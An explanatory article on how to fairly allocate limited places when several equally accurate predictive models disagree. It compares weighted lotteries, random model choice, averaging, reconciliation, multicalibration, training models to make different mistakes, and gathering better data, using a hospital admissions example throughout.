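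Some public schools and medical schools have already admitted students by lottery, and a weighted lottery helped to allocate scarce COVID-19 antibody treatments. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that the inconsistency of human decision-makers is no substitute for a lottery, because it does not distribute chances according to people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

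### Lotteries for people with uncertain scores

A decision-maker can also run the lottery among people whose scores are unreliable. In one version, Jain, Creel and Wilson trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. People ranked in the top k by all 11 models get places. Those ranked in the top k by only some of the models enter a draw, with their chances weighted by the share of models that ranked them there.

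In the Swiss data, a lottery among people about whom the models disagreed worked well with random forests. It filled 32% of the places and lowered utility from 64.3% to 64.1%, while a lottery of the same size near the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%. The smaller loss of utility comes from limiting the lottery to people about whom the models disagree, so anyone whom all 11 models reject has no chance of a place.

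Another version applies to outliers, people whose records are unlike those in the training data. The researchers flagged about 20% of people as outliers using conformal prediction, a method for setting the threshold with a known error rate. They then took the places that outliers would have won on their scores and raffled them among all the outliers, with equal chances.

This lottery can give a place to someone at the bottom of the ranking. But few outliers had high scores, so it involved only 1% to 3% of the places, which works out to a 1% to 4% chance for each outlier. Utility fell by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. High-scoring outliers lose the most, because they give up a certain place for that small chance. They could include a patient whose record is unusual because they are exceptionally ill.

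### Choosing a model at random

Instead of randomising places, a hospital could pick a model at random from the Rashomon set for each round of selection. Each patient's chance then equals the share of models that select them. In the hospital experiment, this would have barely reduced utility, but 15% to 30% of the 320 qualified patients would still have had no chance of getting one of the 250 places.

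Choosing a model at random can also mean giving up the least discriminatory model in the set. A hospital that has found that model would have to weigh its benefit to disadvantaged groups against the variety that random choice provides.

Drawing a separate model for each person can also reduce accuracy. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared this with averaging the scores of 25 good models. Separate draws were 1% to 4% less accurate than averaging on four datasets, which covered incomes, reoffending, mobility and travel times. Their experiment used a pass mark. When places are limited instead, people have to be compared with each other, and scores from different models may not be comparable. Using one randomly drawn model for everyone in a round avoids this problem and fills exactly k places.

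### Averaging and reconciling models

Averaging combines several models' scores for a person into one. Under a fixed pass mark, it cannot help anyone whom every model rejects. If the pass mark is 0.50, for example, the average of several scores below 0.50 is also below 0.50. When places are limited, averaging can sometimes select a person whom every model would reject. Suppose two models rank three patients for one place. The first scores them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the second scores them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The third patient comes second under both models, so neither would select them, but they have the highest average score and get the place if the scores are averaged.

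Averaging therefore helps some consistent runners-up, but it doesn't help a patient whom every model scores at 0.15. It also removes any chance of selection for people whom only a minority of models select. If a hospital always used the same averaged ranking for the same 320 qualified patients and 250 places, at least 70 patients (22%) would miss out every time, even if the ranking were perfect. Choosing among the scoring formulas at random permanently excludes only 15%.

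An ensemble can also abstain when its models disagree, as Cooper and colleagues propose. Someone must then judge those cases another way, but anyone whom all the models reject is still rejected.

Reconciliation goes further than averaging by editing the models until they agree. In the version by Haghighat and colleagues, a program repeats these steps:

1. It finds two models whose scores differ most and collects the validation cases where one scores clearly higher than the other.
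2. It checks the actual outcomes to find which model is less accurate on those cases.
3. It shifts that model's scores towards the outcomes and the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if the model's error falls.

Reconciliation reduced the rate at which pairs of models gave clearly different scores by between 91% and nearly 100%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% relative to simple averaging. But reconciliation relies on disagreements between models to find errors, so it has nothing to correct when all the models underrate the same person. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge this and add two other methods, outlier correction and local patching.

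Outlier correction could make matters worse for hidden qualified people. It finds cases with a positive recorded outcome but a very low average score from the good models. For training cases, it changes the label to negative, and the developer can then retrain the models. This is sensible if the label was a clerical error. But suppose 100 patients score 0.15, 15 of them are qualified, and scores below 0.20 count as very low. The method relabels all 15 as unqualified, so the models are retrained on data in which nobody with such a record needs the programme.

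Local patching compares each model's scores with the outcomes of similar people in the validation data. It can help someone whom every model scores too low, but it raises a score only if more than half of those similar people were qualified. Used alone, it lowered accuracy by 0.5% to 4.2%, perhaps because the researchers compared each person with only five others.

Local patching reduced the average gap between a person's score and the outcomes of 30 similar people by 6% to 14%, but more extreme scores can also lower this gap. If 15% of a group are qualified, scoring everyone at 0 gives an average gap of 0.15, while the correct score of 0.15 gives 0.255. A lower gap can therefore mean harsher scores for a group that includes some qualified people.

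Reconciling scores can also harm the decisions that depend on them, as Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) point out in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*. Suppose a model scores 50 patients at 0.55 when 30% of them are qualified, and another 50 at 0.25 when 70% are. Its scores are 0.10 too low on average. Adding 0.10 to every score reduces the mean squared distance between the scores and the true rates from 0.1325 to 0.1225. But it also raises the first 50 patients to 0.65, so if the cut-off is 0.60, they displace people who were more likely to be qualified. Du, Ngo and Wu therefore design their method to reduce both losses in the decisions and differences between predictions.

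### Correcting scores group by group

A model can underrate a whole group even if its scores are right on average. Multicalibration requires scores to match outcomes within many overlapping groups. Among rural patients with scores near 0.40, for example, about 40% should be qualified, and the same should hold for older patients and for older rural patients.

In *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity*, Globus-Harris and Garg propose building a multicalibrated predictor and then adjusting its decisions to meet a chosen fairness requirement, instead of searching the Rashomon set for a fair model. Searching takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to guarantee that the result will hold on new data. They show that, for fairness measures expressed as constraints on a classifier, their approach Pareto-dominates any search of the set, meaning that no search can offer a better combination of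 accuracy and fairness.

They also ask whether any model in the family does better on a particular group than the model that is best overall. If so, they can combine models into an ensemble that does better than that model on every affected group. Developers could use this method to find groups on which their standard model performs poorly.

These methods would help people whose group the model underrates. If 65% of a group with scores near 0.30 are qualified, correcting their scores would lift them above a cut-off of 0.60. They would take places from people with lower corrected scores, but utility should rise. The main difficulty is getting enough data, because estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 100 known outcomes, the margin of error around 65% is about nine percentage points, and with 25 it is about 19.

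Multicalibration does not help the 15 qualified patients in a group correctly scored 0.15. The guarantees from Globus-Harris and Garg apply to groups and classifiers, so they do not ensure that any particular person gets one of the limited places.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Several models can each be accurate but make mistakes about different people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold ask how a developer with one dataset can produce k such models.

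The simplest method is to train each model on separate data. If each model has a probability q of misjudging a person, k models trained on independent samples all misjudge that person with probability q^k. For q = 0.1 and three models, this is one in 1,000. But the developer needs k times as much data or must accept less accurate models.

The paper's main guarantee covers models trained on the same data by a method that involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights. The method must be "pointwise replicable", meaning that if the developer keeps the random choices fixed and replaces the training sample with a new one, the prediction for any given person stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. A mistake about someone then depends mostly on the random choices, which are drawn afresh for each model, rather than on the shared data.

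If q is below 0.5, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of training sample:

probability that all k models misjudge the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and ten models, the bound is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Raising q to 0.4 increases the bound to 35%, and at q = 0.45 or above it offers no protection, so the people most at risk of repeated rejection benefit least.

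Replicability also requires a lot of data. The necessary sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or faster, and 1/ρ² is 10,000 when ρ = 0.01. Splitting the data between ten models requires only ten times the usual sample, and Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold recommend this approach unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

Using different models helps only if they can make mistakes about different people. Suppose the average error rate is 10%. If everyone faces the same 10% risk of being misjudged, two independently trained models will both misjudge 1% of people. If every model instead misjudges the same tenth of people, both will misjudge all of that 10%.

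Building on a shared foundation model can undo much of the benefit of using different models. Suppose half of all foundation models lead to a 90% chance of misjudging a particular person, and the other half to a 10% chance. If ten developers each choose a foundation model independently, the chance that all ten misjudge that person is 0.1%. If they all start from the same one, the chance is 17%.

The guarantee does not cover the hospital's problem. It assumes that a person's recorded features determine the right answer, but patients with identical records can have different outcomes. If 15% of patients with a certain record are qualified, almost any accurate model will reject everyone with that record, so q is close to 1 for the qualified patients. The guarantee also applies to separate yes-or-no decisions with no limit on places.

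### More cases, new features and better labels

Adding cases to the training data can help people whose records are informative but whose group is missing from it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* gives the example of a rare subgroup of qualified people. If the subgroup makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject them. A sample of 7,000 lowers the chance to about 0.1%. In the worst case the paper analyses, every training method needs this extra data.

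When qualified and unqualified people have the same records, adding more cases does not help tell them apart. Of the remedies considered here, only new information about each person can do that. Suppose 100 patients score 0.15, and a new test comes back positive for 14 of them, 12 of whom are qualified. The hospital can give those 14 patients places that would otherwise have gone to patients who scored 0.60, of whom eight or nine would have been qualified. The number of qualified patients selected rises by three or four, and 12 qualified people whom every earlier model rejected get a place. Raffling the same 14 places among the 100 patients would have given only about two to qualified patients.

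The hospital has to pay for 100 tests, and patients have to give up time and some privacy. It must also test people with low scores, because it will miss all 12 if it tests only patients near the cut-off or those its models disagree about. The test may be least available to patients who rarely see a doctor, so a model that uses results only where they exist could miss them again.

Better labels help people whom the old label misrepresented, such as patients whose low medical costs hid their poor health. Changing the label changes the ranking, which may raise utility, but some people whom the old label favoured will lose their places. A hospital must also measure health directly, which may mean examining patients instead of relying on billing records.

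Outcome data is harder for employers to get because they see the performance only of people they hire. A lottery can supply some of the missing data. Suppose a firm reserves ten places a year for applicants who score 0.15 and would otherwise have hired applicants who score 0.60. If the scores are right, it loses four or five good hires a year. After ten years it has 100 outcomes, and if 40 of those people did well instead of the expected 15, it has found a serious error that always hiring the top scorers would have hidden. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite this chance to learn as one reason not to keep selecting the same people.

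Better information also reduces the utility lost by using a lottery. If the hospital could identify all 320 qualified patients, it could fill its 250 places by drawing names at random from that group without losing any utility. At least 70 qualified patients would still miss out in each round, but each qualified patient would have a 78% chance of a place. A given patient would have about a one in four million chance of missing out in all of ten independent draws.
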